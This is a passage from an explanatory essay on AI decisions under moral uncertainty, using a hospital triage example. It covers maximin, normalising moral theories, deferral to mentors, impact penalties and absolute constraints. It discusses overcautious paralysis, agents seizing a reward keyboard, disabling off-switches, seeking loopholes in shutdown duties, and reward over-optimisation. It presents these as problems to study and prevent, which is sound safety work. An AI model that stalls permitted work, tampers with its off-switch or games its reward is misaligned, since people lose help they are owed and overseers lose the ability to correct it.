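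A natural alternative is to put the zero at the line between right and wrong. MacAskill and colleagues mostly call an option permissible only if no alternative is more choiceworthy. On that definition, each theory's best option scores zero, and maximin becomes minimax regret. Someone who thinks people may do less than the best would draw the line lower, perhaps at waiting. The choice between maximin and minimax regret then depends on how much morality demands of us, on which moral theories disagree.

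The status quo also depends on a forecast. Suppose that if the system shuts down, the hospitals will buy a competitor's scheme that scores 6 for welfare, 5 for priority to the worst off and −60 for patients' rights. Relative to that scheme, full rollout gains 4, 3 and 20 points, while limited rollout loses a point under each of the first two theories. Maximin now picks full rollout, even though it overrides the refusals, because the competitor's scheme would have overridden more of them.

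Syed and Schapire's method uses a demonstrator's policy as its zero. Like the reference policy in the correlation method, this policy can protect established wrongs, because the method rejects any change from it that scores worse under even one theory. If the doctors override some refusals, and respecting those refusals would lower welfare by 2 points and raise rights by 20, an agent with only those two choices keeps overriding.

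Language-model researchers use a similar baseline for a more technical reason. A reward model trained on human preferences predicts which of two answers people prefer from only the difference between their scores, so adding any constant to all its scores for a prompt leaves its predictions unchanged. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that this makes the lowest score across several such models meaningless, because each model's scores may include a different constant. They add a small penalty to training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* instead sets each model's zero at the average score of the policy that produced the training data, and estimates that average from examples the model didn't train on.

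Without such a correction, a worst-case guarantee can hold and still be useless. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) argues that taking the lowest reward prevents over-optimisation as long as at least one model doesn't overestimate the true reward. A model whose scores are all 100 points too low meets that condition. Its score would be the lowest almost every time, so the ensemble would be no better than that one model at telling good answers from bad.

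Nash bargaining needs a disagreement point, which could also serve as maximin's zero. One possibility is a lottery in which each theory dictates the policy with a probability equal to its credence. In the hospital example, this means full rollout 90% of the time and waiting the other 10%, with expected scores of 9, 7.2 and −36. The policy with the largest minimum gain over that lottery chooses full rollout with a probability of about 89% and limited rollout otherwise. This baseline makes the result depend on the designers' credences again, and patients who refuse treatment get very little protection.

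### Normalising the theories

Designers who doubt that theories share a scale can construct one from the scores. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating each theory's best available option as equally good and each theory's worst as equally bad. On a scale from 0 to 1, full rollout then scores 1, 1 and 0 under the three theories, limited rollout scores 0.5, 0.5 and 0.975, and waiting scores 0, 0 and 1. Maximin picks limited rollout because its lowest score is 0.5, while the other two options each have a lowest score of 0.

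This method, range normalisation, gives maximin both a unit and a zero. But every theory's best option scores 1, so any option's score is 1 minus its regret, and maximin and minimax regret again choose the same option. As with minimax regret, adding an option nobody would choose can change the result.

MacAskill and colleagues object that the range depends only on the two most extreme options. In their example, Sophie has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory whose scale runs from forcing 10 billion people to live in agony to saving 10 billion lives. She has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying and puts almost every act at the top or bottom of its scale. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. If the ranges over all possible options are equal, lying is as bad under the absolutist theory as the agony of 10 billion people is under the utilitarian one, so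 someone who averages the theories by credence has to tell the truth.

They instead propose equalising the variance, the average squared distance of a theory's scores from their mean. They argue that this gives equally credible theories an equal say, because a theory that scored every option the same would have no influence, and the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures how far a theory is from that. They don't equalise the means, because the means don't affect how averaging ranks the options.

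The theories' means do affect what maximin chooses. If the three hospital theories have equal variance and waiting is set to zero on each, the options' lowest scores are −2.15, −0.05 and 0, so the system waits. If each theory's mean is set to zero instead, the lowest scores are −1.41, 0 and −1.22, so the system picks limited rollout. Variance normalisation is therefore not enough for maximin, which also requires a choice of zero.

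The mean is a poor candidate for that zero because it depends on how people count the options. In one of the book's examples, two theories each have a mean of 10 across four options. When the agent divides the last option into two morally equivalent versions, the means become 8 and 12.4. MacAskill and colleagues solve this by giving each option a weight, which its versions share. Gustafsson (2022) replies in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that the weights don't help when somebody adds a duplicate option instead of dividing an existing one.

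Gustafsson's main objection is that normalising separately for each choice can lead to a plan that is worse than another under every theory. Suppose an agent has equal credence in two theories, and a new argument will soon raise one of them to 60%. If the argument favours the first theory, the agent will choose between a risky option, which scores 5 under that theory and 1 under the other, and a safe option, which scores 4 under both. If it favours the second theory, the risky option's scores are reversed. In each choice, the two options differ by 1 point under one theory and 3 under the other, but normalising by range or variance makes these differences equal. An agent who averages the normalised scores by credence therefore takes the risky option each time and expects 3.4 under either theory. An agent using maximin after range normalisation would toss a coin each time and expect 3.7. Always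 taking the safe option would give 4.

An agent can avoid this by normalising once, over whole plans. Gustafsson objects that the agent's later choices would then depend on options it can no longer reach. That dependence seems a fairly minor drawback when designers fix a system's whole policy in advance, as they do with the maximin linear program.

MacAskill and colleagues recommend normalisation only for theories that can't be compared, and think it distorts theories that can. In their example, two versions of utilitarianism give people the same value, but only the second counts animals. A world of 100 people is worth 100 under both, and adding 800 animals raises its value to 500 under the second. Equalising the ranges cuts the value of the 100 people to 20 under the second theory, so the two theories no longer give people the same value.

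### Can moral theories share a scale?

Sceptics say theories have no common scale to distort. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms fix a theory's scores only up to a positive factor and an added constant, so neither the unit nor the zero means anything outside the theory.

Even the first two rows of the hospital table are hard to put on a common scale. Priority to the worst off could be the welfare theory with extra concern for people who are badly off, or the welfare theory with less concern for everyone else. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the problem with a drug that gives a person nine more years of life. Under the welfare theory, the drug is worth 9 whatever the person's age. If the priority theory values a life at the square root of its length, the drug is worth 1 for someone aged 16 (√25 − √16) and about 0.54 for someone aged 64. Matching the theories on the younger patient makes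 one priority point worth 9 welfare points, and matching them on the older patient makes it worth about 17.

MacAskill and colleagues reject general scepticism about comparing moral theories, because people make some of these comparisons easily. Most of us understand the claim that our duty to give to the poor is much stronger if the philosopher Peter Singer is right than if he is wrong. Tarsney's *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* builds on cases like this and compares only theories that share principles. MacAskill and colleagues prefer a universal scale that exists independently of any theory.

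These comparisons mostly concern units. MacAskill and colleagues explain that "killing animals is a much more severe wrong if they have rights" is shorthand for a claim about the difference between killing and not killing. Two theories can agree on the size of that difference without settling which theory scores either act higher. A universal scale might also make levels comparable if it had a real zero, as electric charge does, but someone would still have to find out where each theory's options lie on it.

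Carr's *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* is more optimistic. It calls comparing theories with numerical scores the easy problem, on the ground that several promising solutions exist. The hard problem is comparing theories that seem only to rank options. Few plausible theories may be like that. A theory that only ranked options could rank giving $4,999 to a malaria charity below giving $5,000, and bombing a school below both, but it couldn't represent the bombing as much worse. Carr suggests giving vaguer theories a range of acceptable scorings, and handling vague comparisons between theories the same way.

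Carr also favours an approach that doesn't use complete theories. The agent divides its credence among hypotheses about the options themselves, such as that an act is "okay, though nothing to applaud" or "downright monstrous", and people stipulate how these descriptions compare. This might provide the levels that maximin needs, but the hospital's designers would have to say whether waiting is worse if welfare is what matters than if rights are what matter.

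A range of scales can be enough for a partial answer, but that answer can depend on where the zero is. Suppose the designers keep their credences but can say only that the rights scores should be multiplied by something between 0.1 and 10. One rule that Carr discusses picks the option whose lowest average across the range is highest. With waiting as the zero, the lowest averages are −31.6 for full rollout, 3.2 for limited rollout and 0 for waiting, so the rule picks limited rollout. If the designers instead put the rights theory's zero at full rollout before multiplying, the lowest averages are 8.4 for full rollout, about 4.6 for limited rollout and 0.4 for waiting, so the rule picks full rollout.

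The philosopher Isaac Levi's rule, which Carr also considers, avoids this problem because it compares options only on the same scale. It permits any option that has the highest average on at least one scale in the range. Full rollout has the highest average when the multiplier is below about 1.08, and limited rollout does from there up to 10. The designers would still have to choose between those two, but waiting is impermissible no matter where they put the zero.

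## Does caution prevent catastrophe or stop the agent acting

A hospital system that waits never overrides a refusal, but it also helps no one with the new scheme. It is paralyzed, meaning it stays at its baseline because every alternative is bad under some candidate objective. Only some conflicts between theories cause paralysis, and the mathematics of maximin gives an exact test for which ones do.

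### The condition for paralysis

Set the baseline's score at 0 under every candidate. The agent can always stay at the baseline, so its best floor v\* is never below 0. It is above 0 only if some policy, possibly a random one, beats the baseline under every candidate at once. By the minimax theorem, v\* is also the average score of the best policy under the least favourable weights. So v\* is 0 exactly when some weighting of the candidates makes the baseline optimal:

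no π has Vᵢ(π) > 0 for every *i*, exactly when some *w* gives Σ wᵢ·Vᵢ(π) ≤ 0 for every π.

A policy that gains under every candidate also gains under every weighted average of them, so no weighting can favour the baseline over it. Conversely, the minimax theorem shows that if no such policy exists, some weighting justifies keeping the baseline. In the hospital example, one such weighting puts 5% on welfare, 5% on priority to the worst off and 90% on patients' rights. Limited rollout then averages −0.45 and full rollout −35.1, compared with 0 for waiting.

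An agent that cannot guarantee a gain may still have a harmless option. The scheme with an opt-out scored 4, 3 and 0, so it doesn't guarantee a gain, but maximin permits it because it never loses. The agent is paralysed only if every alternative to the baseline loses under some candidate. This happens whenever the weighting that favours the baseline gives some weight to every candidate, as the 5–5–90 weighting does. No such weighting exists once the opt-out scheme is available, because the scheme averages above 0 if welfare or priority has any weight.

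Adding candidate theories to the set can cause paralysis but never cure it. If each theory independently has a 90% chance of approving a proposed action, the chance that all of them approve is 73% with three theories, 35% with ten, and 0.5% with fifty. Adding policies has the opposite effect, so designers may gain more by inventing better options, such as the opt-out, than by arguing about which theories to drop.

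A set that contains an objective and its opposite is the extreme case, as the reversed hospital theories showed. Equal weights on the two give every policy an average of 0. This is still possible when the scales differ. If the reversed theory's scores are tripled, weights of 3/4 on the original and 1/4 on the reverse also give an average of 0. The small bonus for a working objective, which gave the low-impact agent a reason to act, doesn't help if the set contains the reverse of that objective. Each point gained on the task then adds a bonus of ε but lowers the worst score by at least a full point, so with ε below 1 the agent makes no progress on the task.

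Real theories are rarely complete opposites, so the deadlock usually covers only what they disagree about. Suppose one theory adds a point for every refusal the hospital overrides to save a life, another subtracts a point, and both add a point for every infection prevented. A plan that changes only the number of overrides always lowers the score under one theory. But a plan that prevents five infections and leads to two more overrides adds 7 points under the first theory and 3 under the second, so the agent can adopt it.

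### Theories that condemn waiting

Waiting looks safe in the hospital example because it scores 0 under every theory. A fourth theory might hold that a hospital abandons its patients if it could help them and doesn't. Under that theory, full rollout might score 0, limited rollout −5 and waiting −20.

| | Full rollout | Limited rollout | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth theory, raw scores | 0 | −5 | −20 |
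| Lowest of all four theories, raw scores | −40 | −5 | −20 |
| Fourth theory, measured from waiting | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Lowest of all four theories, measured from waiting | −40 | −1 | 0 |

Leaving lotteries aside, maximin picks limited rollout on the raw scores. If scores are instead measured relative to waiting, waiting scores zero under every theory, so the fourth theory's low score for waiting no longer counts against it and the system waits. The system would still wait if the fourth theory gave waiting a raw score of −20 million, because limited rollout would still score one point below waiting under the rights theory.

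Inaction therefore counts as safe only because the designers stipulated that it does. This is reasonable for a robot vacuum cleaner, which does no harm by stopping, but much less reasonable for a car on a motorway or a triage system with a queue of patients.

### How much over-caution has anyone seen?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their Lavaland robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids unfamiliar lava. They did not measure this, but it follows from the condition for paralysis. If the training maps contain no gold, some of the robot's sampled reward functions will assign gold a positive value and others a negative one. Because the candidates include opposites on that one feature, the robot leaves the gold alone. The researchers expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be an important part of the remedy.

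Measurements are scarce. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) cites, through a later survey, experiments in which Gaskett (2003) found that extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Gaskett proposed a milder rule under which the agent expects its worst action only some of the time. The agents in those experiments planned for the worst that could happen in the world, so the finding bears only indirectly on pessimism about moral theories.

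*The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025) offers weaker evidence. It describes a simulated robot that stands still between two almost equally good routes. The robot's controller recalculates at every step and applies a small penalty for starting to move, so doing nothing always scores slightly better than committing to a route. Howard built the example by hand to illustrate the fault, and it doesn't show how common the fault is. The cause also differs from a conflict between objectives. A rule that makes the robot commit to a route for a few steps would get it moving, but no such rule would help an agent whose candidate objectives really conflict.

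Robots with ordinary planners, by contrast, tend to act when they should abstain. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested whether six models that can plan a robot's actions would abstain when they should, using about 6,000 instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, which Google built for robots, abstained in only 16.5% of cases. On average, the models abstained in 41.3% of cases where the object in the instruction was missing, and in 2.6% of cases where the instruction could refer to several objects. More reasoning made them worse at abstaining, perhaps because it helped them construct plausible workarounds. These results are not evidence about maximin, but they suggest that too little caution is currently the more common problem.

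### Handing the decision to a mentor

An agent doesn't have to choose between acting and waiting if it can hand the decision to a mentor, meaning a human or a policy that people already trust. Cohen and Hutter design an idealised agent that does this. At each step:

1. The agent updates the probabilities of its world-models. Each world-model predicts what the agent will observe next and how much reward it will receive, given everything so far.
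2. It keeps the most probable world-models until together they cover more than a chosen share β of its belief.
3. It finds the policy whose lowest expected return among those models is highest. Call that lowest return Y.
4. It draws a world-model and a model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates the return X that this mentor would get in that world.
5. It adds a random positive number Z to Y. If X is larger than the sum, or if Y is 0, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its own policy.

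Returns lie between 0 and 1. If Z is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, an agent with X = 0.8 and Y = 0.5 has a 15% chance of deferring. The agent defers more often when the mentor seems able to gain more.

Because the world-models predict reward as well as events, worst-case optimization can account for uncertainty about the objective. Cohen and Hutter give an informal example in which people type the agent's reward into a keyboard. One model predicts that the reward is whatever number someone enters, and another predicts that it depends on how satisfied the people are. An ordinary agent might seize the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models in its set expects little reward from seizing it, because the people would be dissatisfied and the second model would predict a low reward.

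Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually earns at least as much as the mentor's, and that the probability of the agent deferring to the mentor falls towards 0. They also prove that if β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, so either the mentor causes it first or it never happens.

The result about new events holds without anyone defining which events are bad. For any event E, such as the closure of a ward, that a computer could detect within certain limits of time and memory, one of the world-models matches the true world until E happens and then predicts a reward of 0 forever. Nothing the agent observes before E can distinguish this pessimistic model from the true one, so the pessimistic model's probability stays at a fixed fraction *c* of the true model's. If β is high enough to keep the pessimistic model in the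 set, any policy that immediately causes E has a worst case of 0. The agent then either prefers another policy or defers.

The chance that this protection fails is at most (1 − β)/(c·w), where *w* is the true model's initial probability. If *w* is 1% and *c* is one in a thousand, the formula guarantees a chance of failure below 1% only when β is above 0.9999999. A long initial period in which the mentor makes every decision would raise *w* and lower the required β. If *w* rose to 50%, β would need to be above 0.999995.

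The argument applies equally to good events. If no hospital in the network has ever used an opt-out form, the first use is as unprecedented as the first ward closure, so the mentor has to use one first. The agent can also follow the mentor's bad precedents.

Even so, the agent does not just copy the mentor. In one of the paper's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2. The agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time, however high β is.

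The calculations are intractable unless the set of world-models is very simple, and the results require the true world to be in that set. The results about matching the mentor and asking less often also require a correct model of the mentor among the agent's candidates. They hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long convergence takes.

The greater difficulty for moral uncertainty is that the agent has to observe its reward. If the three hospital theories are world-models that agree about everything observable and differ only in an unseen moral score, their credences stay at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 forever. The agent then ignores patients' rights if β is below 0.9, and considers all three theories if β is 0.9 or above. If the scores are rescaled so that −40 becomes 0 and 10 becomes 1, and each decision is treated as separate, waiting scores 0.8 under every theory, so the agent would choose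 it on its own. The mentor might instead choose limited rollout, which scores 0.9, 0.88 and 0.78 under the three theories.

The agent defers to the mentor with probability 5% when it draws the welfare theory, 4% when it draws the priority theory, and never when it draws the rights theory. The mentor therefore makes 4.2% of the decisions, and the agent waits the rest of the time. The mentor's share never falls, and if the welfare theory is right, the agent never does as well as the mentor. The protection against unprecedented events still holds, because it doesn't depend on telling the models apart by their rewards.

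### When some mistakes are permanent

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that never sees its reward and learns only from a mentor's actions. A catastrophe is any irreparable harm. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. Average performance is a poor guide here because an agent with a 1% risk in each round has a 63% chance of causing a catastrophe within 100 rounds.

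Their first result is that, in the worst case, any agent that asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid one for sure.

The outlook improves if the mentor's policy belongs to a known family that is simple enough to learn from examples, and if the agent can carry lessons over from one situation to a similar one. Formally, if the agent copies what the mentor did in situation x′ when it is in situation x, the payoff may change by at most L times the distance between the two situations. One version of the result also requires that the situations not be too concentrated on a few cases. The total risk that the agent adds to the mentor's then goes to 0 as the planned number of rounds grows, and so does the share of rounds in which it asks for help.

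*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that must also earn reward. In one example, an agent must choose between two unlabelled actions. One leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever, so the agent can't learn which is which by trying them. Some earlier theories would count an agent that chose badly as a success, because nothing it did afterwards could have increased its reward. Plaut and colleagues instead define regret as the difference between the agent's total reward and what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point.

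Their algorithm works as follows:

1. A learning program, trained on some of the mentor's earlier answers, proposes an action.
2. The agent checks whether it has already seen the mentor take that action in a sufficiently similar state.
3. If it has, it takes the proposed action. If it hasn't, it asks the mentor and copies the answer.
4. It also asks at random from time to time, so that the learning program keeps improving.

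Both the regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps T, so the average regret and the rate of asking go to 0, though perhaps slowly. The bound is roughly proportional to T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where *n* is the number of dimensions that describe a state. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, the bound is about 32,000 questions if *n* is 1 and about 530,000 if *n* is 10. A patient's medical record has far more than ten dimensions. Starting with recorded decisions could reduce the number of questions considerably, as Plaut and colleagues suggest.

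The agent must also measure similarity perfectly, which is close to an unsolved problem in machine learning, and it must observe the whole state. Plaut and colleagues defend the assumption about similar states with the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which usually carry about the same risk. In ethics, small differences can matter a lot. The records of a patient who consents and one who refuses may differ in a single entry, yet the agent would have to treat the two patients as far apart.

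Because the agent never sees payoffs, its behaviour can't depend on them, so a single run satisfies the bound on catastrophe for every payoff function that meets the similarity condition. This is unusually attractive for moral uncertainty because the designers don't have to list the moral theories or give them credences. But the guarantee is only that the agent will do about as well as the mentor by each theory's standard. If the mentor often overrides patients' refusals, the agent may do so too, and by the standard of patients' rights, both would be acting wrongly.

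### Mentors who are uncertain too

A hospital ethics panel has no better access to the correct moral theory than the system's designers have. Even if the panel has the same credences as the system, its verdict will depend on whether it averages, follows maximin or minimises regret, just as the system's did. Deferring to the panel leaves the choice of rule to its members, who may never have discussed it.

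There are still good reasons to defer to a panel. It can notice a consideration that no theory in the set includes, hear from the people affected, and answer for its decision afterwards. These reasons apply to difficult choices in general and don't depend on the panel knowing which theory is right. But the panel needs time, so if a patient needs a bed within minutes, referring the case has much the same effect as waiting.

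The proofs also fit a morally uncertain mentor rather badly. Plaut and colleagues allow the mentor to be mistaken, but assume it always gives the same answer in the same state. A panel acting as mentor that splits six to four on refusals might answer differently depending on who attends. Cohen and Hutter allow mentors whose behaviour is random or depends on the past, as long as the agent's candidate models include the right one.

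Asking fewer questions over time is a drawback if moral views improve. Suppose the panel approves overriding refusals in emergencies, then changes its mind after the system has almost stopped asking. The system now classifies emergencies as familiar, so it keeps overriding refusals. An agent that needs less and less supervision is a success to an engineer, but a hospital might prefer one that keeps raising old questions. The hospital could schedule regular reviews, but the agent would then be less self-sufficient than the theorems guarantee.

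### Preserving the ability to change course

Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced, needs neither a mentor nor a set that contains the right objective. As with the side-effect penalties mentioned earlier, the agent pursues its ordinary reward R but pays for changing its ability to pursue auxiliary rewards:

R(s, a) − λ·Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

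Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward of type *i* that the agent could collect if it took action *a* now, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. An agent that keeps its options open in this way should leave people able to fix their mistakes later.

The penalty applies to increases in the agent's ability to pursue objectives as well as decreases. Disabling its off-switch makes an agent better able to pursue nearly every objective, so a penalty on decreases alone would not discourage it.

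Turner and colleagues tried the method in five small grid worlds, with 30 auxiliary rewards drawn at random. In each world the agent could cause a particular side effect:

- pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner;
- bumping into a person;
- disabling an off-switch;
- rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back;
- stopping a pallet that was on its way to someone.

An agent that planned ahead with the penalty behaved well in all five worlds, while an ordinary learning agent did so in two. In the crate world, as few as five random auxiliary rewards were enough. A version that learned by trial and error instead of planning failed the off-switch test because the effects of disabling the switch appeared too late for it to count them.

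The vase test shows how a bad definition of inaction can cause harm. When the researchers compared each state with what would have happened if the agent had never acted, the agent saved the vase, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. Comparing each state with the result of doing nothing at just that step removed the incentive to put the vase back.

This method can also paralyze the agent. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 but ends the episode, so the agent loses all of its ability to collect auxiliary rewards and receives a penalty of λ. If λ is above 1, the penalty exceeds the reward, and the agent never reaches the goal. Designers can start with a large λ and lower it until the agent does something useful.

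Attainable utility preservation can handle opposite objectives because the agent only has to preserve its ability to pursue each one. But an act can be wrong without closing off any options. After overriding one refusal, the triage system is still about as able to respect the next, so the penalty would be close to 0 even though the rights theory condemns the act. Waiting has a penalty of exactly 0, however many patients die. The method is therefore better suited to preventing irreversible damage than to protecting people's rights.

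### Forbidding some acts outright

*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes giving AI systems absolute constraints, which forbid certain acts whatever good they might do. One argument for this does not require believing in absolute moral rules. Suppose we think there is one chance in a billion that we would want an AI system to kill millions of people, and one chance in a hundred that the system is misaligned in a way that inclines it to do so. If it is inclined to kill them, the reason is about ten million times more likely to be misalignment than that we would want it to, so a ban is a sensible precaution.

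An absolute constraint can also stop the agent acting. If a duty not to kill forbids every act with any chance of killing someone, it forbids driving to the shops, but if it forbids only acts that are certain to kill, it permits very risky ones. Barrington has the agent calculate how much each option can be expected to violate its duties, round that to the nearest multiple of a number *n*, and pick the option with the smallest rounded violation. The agent settles ties by expected value.

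Rounding the expected violation works better than ignoring small probabilities. If *n* is a tenth of a death, a 1% risk of killing one person rounds to 0, but a 1% risk of killing 100 people counts as one death. A rule that ignored all 1% risks would treat the two alike.

Suppose the duty in the hospital example is to respect refusals, and the rights theory's scores measure expected violations. For any *n* between 2 and 80, the violation rounds to 0 under limited rollout but not under full rollout. Limited rollout then ties with waiting and wins on expected value. With *n* = 1, the system waits. Someone still has to choose *n*, but limited rollout wins over a wide range of values, and the agent can act without improving on the baseline by every theory's standard.

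Small risks can still add up. An agent might take a hundred separate actions that each carry a 1% risk of killing someone, and round every one of those risks to 0. Barrington suggests rounding more finely once an agent has already taken some risk, which would matter a lot for a system that makes thousands of decisions a day.

Like several other cautious rules, this one violates the sure-thing principle. Barrington imagines that Ronnie is pointing a revolver at Amber, with one of its 100 chambers loaded. If Ronnie knows the loaded chamber has come up, he shouldn't pull the trigger, because killing is forbidden, even though firing would save many other people. If he knows the chamber is empty, he still shouldn't, because he would frighten Amber for nothing. But if he doesn't know which it is, the 1% risk of killing her may round to 0, in which case he should pull the trigger. Barrington accepts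 this because an absolutist isn't trying to maximise value.

The duties are harder to specify correctly. A system forbidden to kill might instead make people so miserable that they kill themselves. The same problem affects Barrington's proposal for shutdown, which gives the system a duty not to interfere with the off-switch and a duty to comply when someone presses it. This avoids the need to make the system indifferent to being switched off, but a capable system would have a reason to look for loopholes in both duties. Designers also take a moral side when they decide which duties are absolute, just as they do when they choose the candidate reward functions.

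### What prevents catastrophe, and on which assumptions

Proofs support some of these approaches. Others rest on small simulations or on argument alone.

| Approach | What it prevents | Main assumptions | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin measured from a baseline | Expected losses, relative to the baseline, under any listed theory | The right theory is in the set or is a blend of theories in it | Proof |
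| Cohen and Hutter's agent | Unprecedented events, unless the mentor causes them | The true world is among the models, β is very close to 1, and computation is unlimited | Proof |
| Plaut and colleagues' algorithms | Much more risk than the mentor would run | Similar situations are similarly safe, the agent can recognise them, and the mentor's policy is learnable | Proof |
| Attainable utility preservation | Large changes in what the agent could do later | Harmful acts also change what the agent could do | Five grid worlds |
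| Absolute constraints | Large expected violations of listed duties | Designers specify the duties well, and training instils them | Argument |

Unlike the maximin guarantee, the proofs about mentors cover harms that nobody thought to list. But their protection depends on the mentor's judgment, so they don't cover a catastrophe that looks like good practice to the mentor. None of the proofs would help patients who die because the hospital never starts the scheme, since waiting is the baseline in the maximin proof and may be what the mentor would choose in the others.
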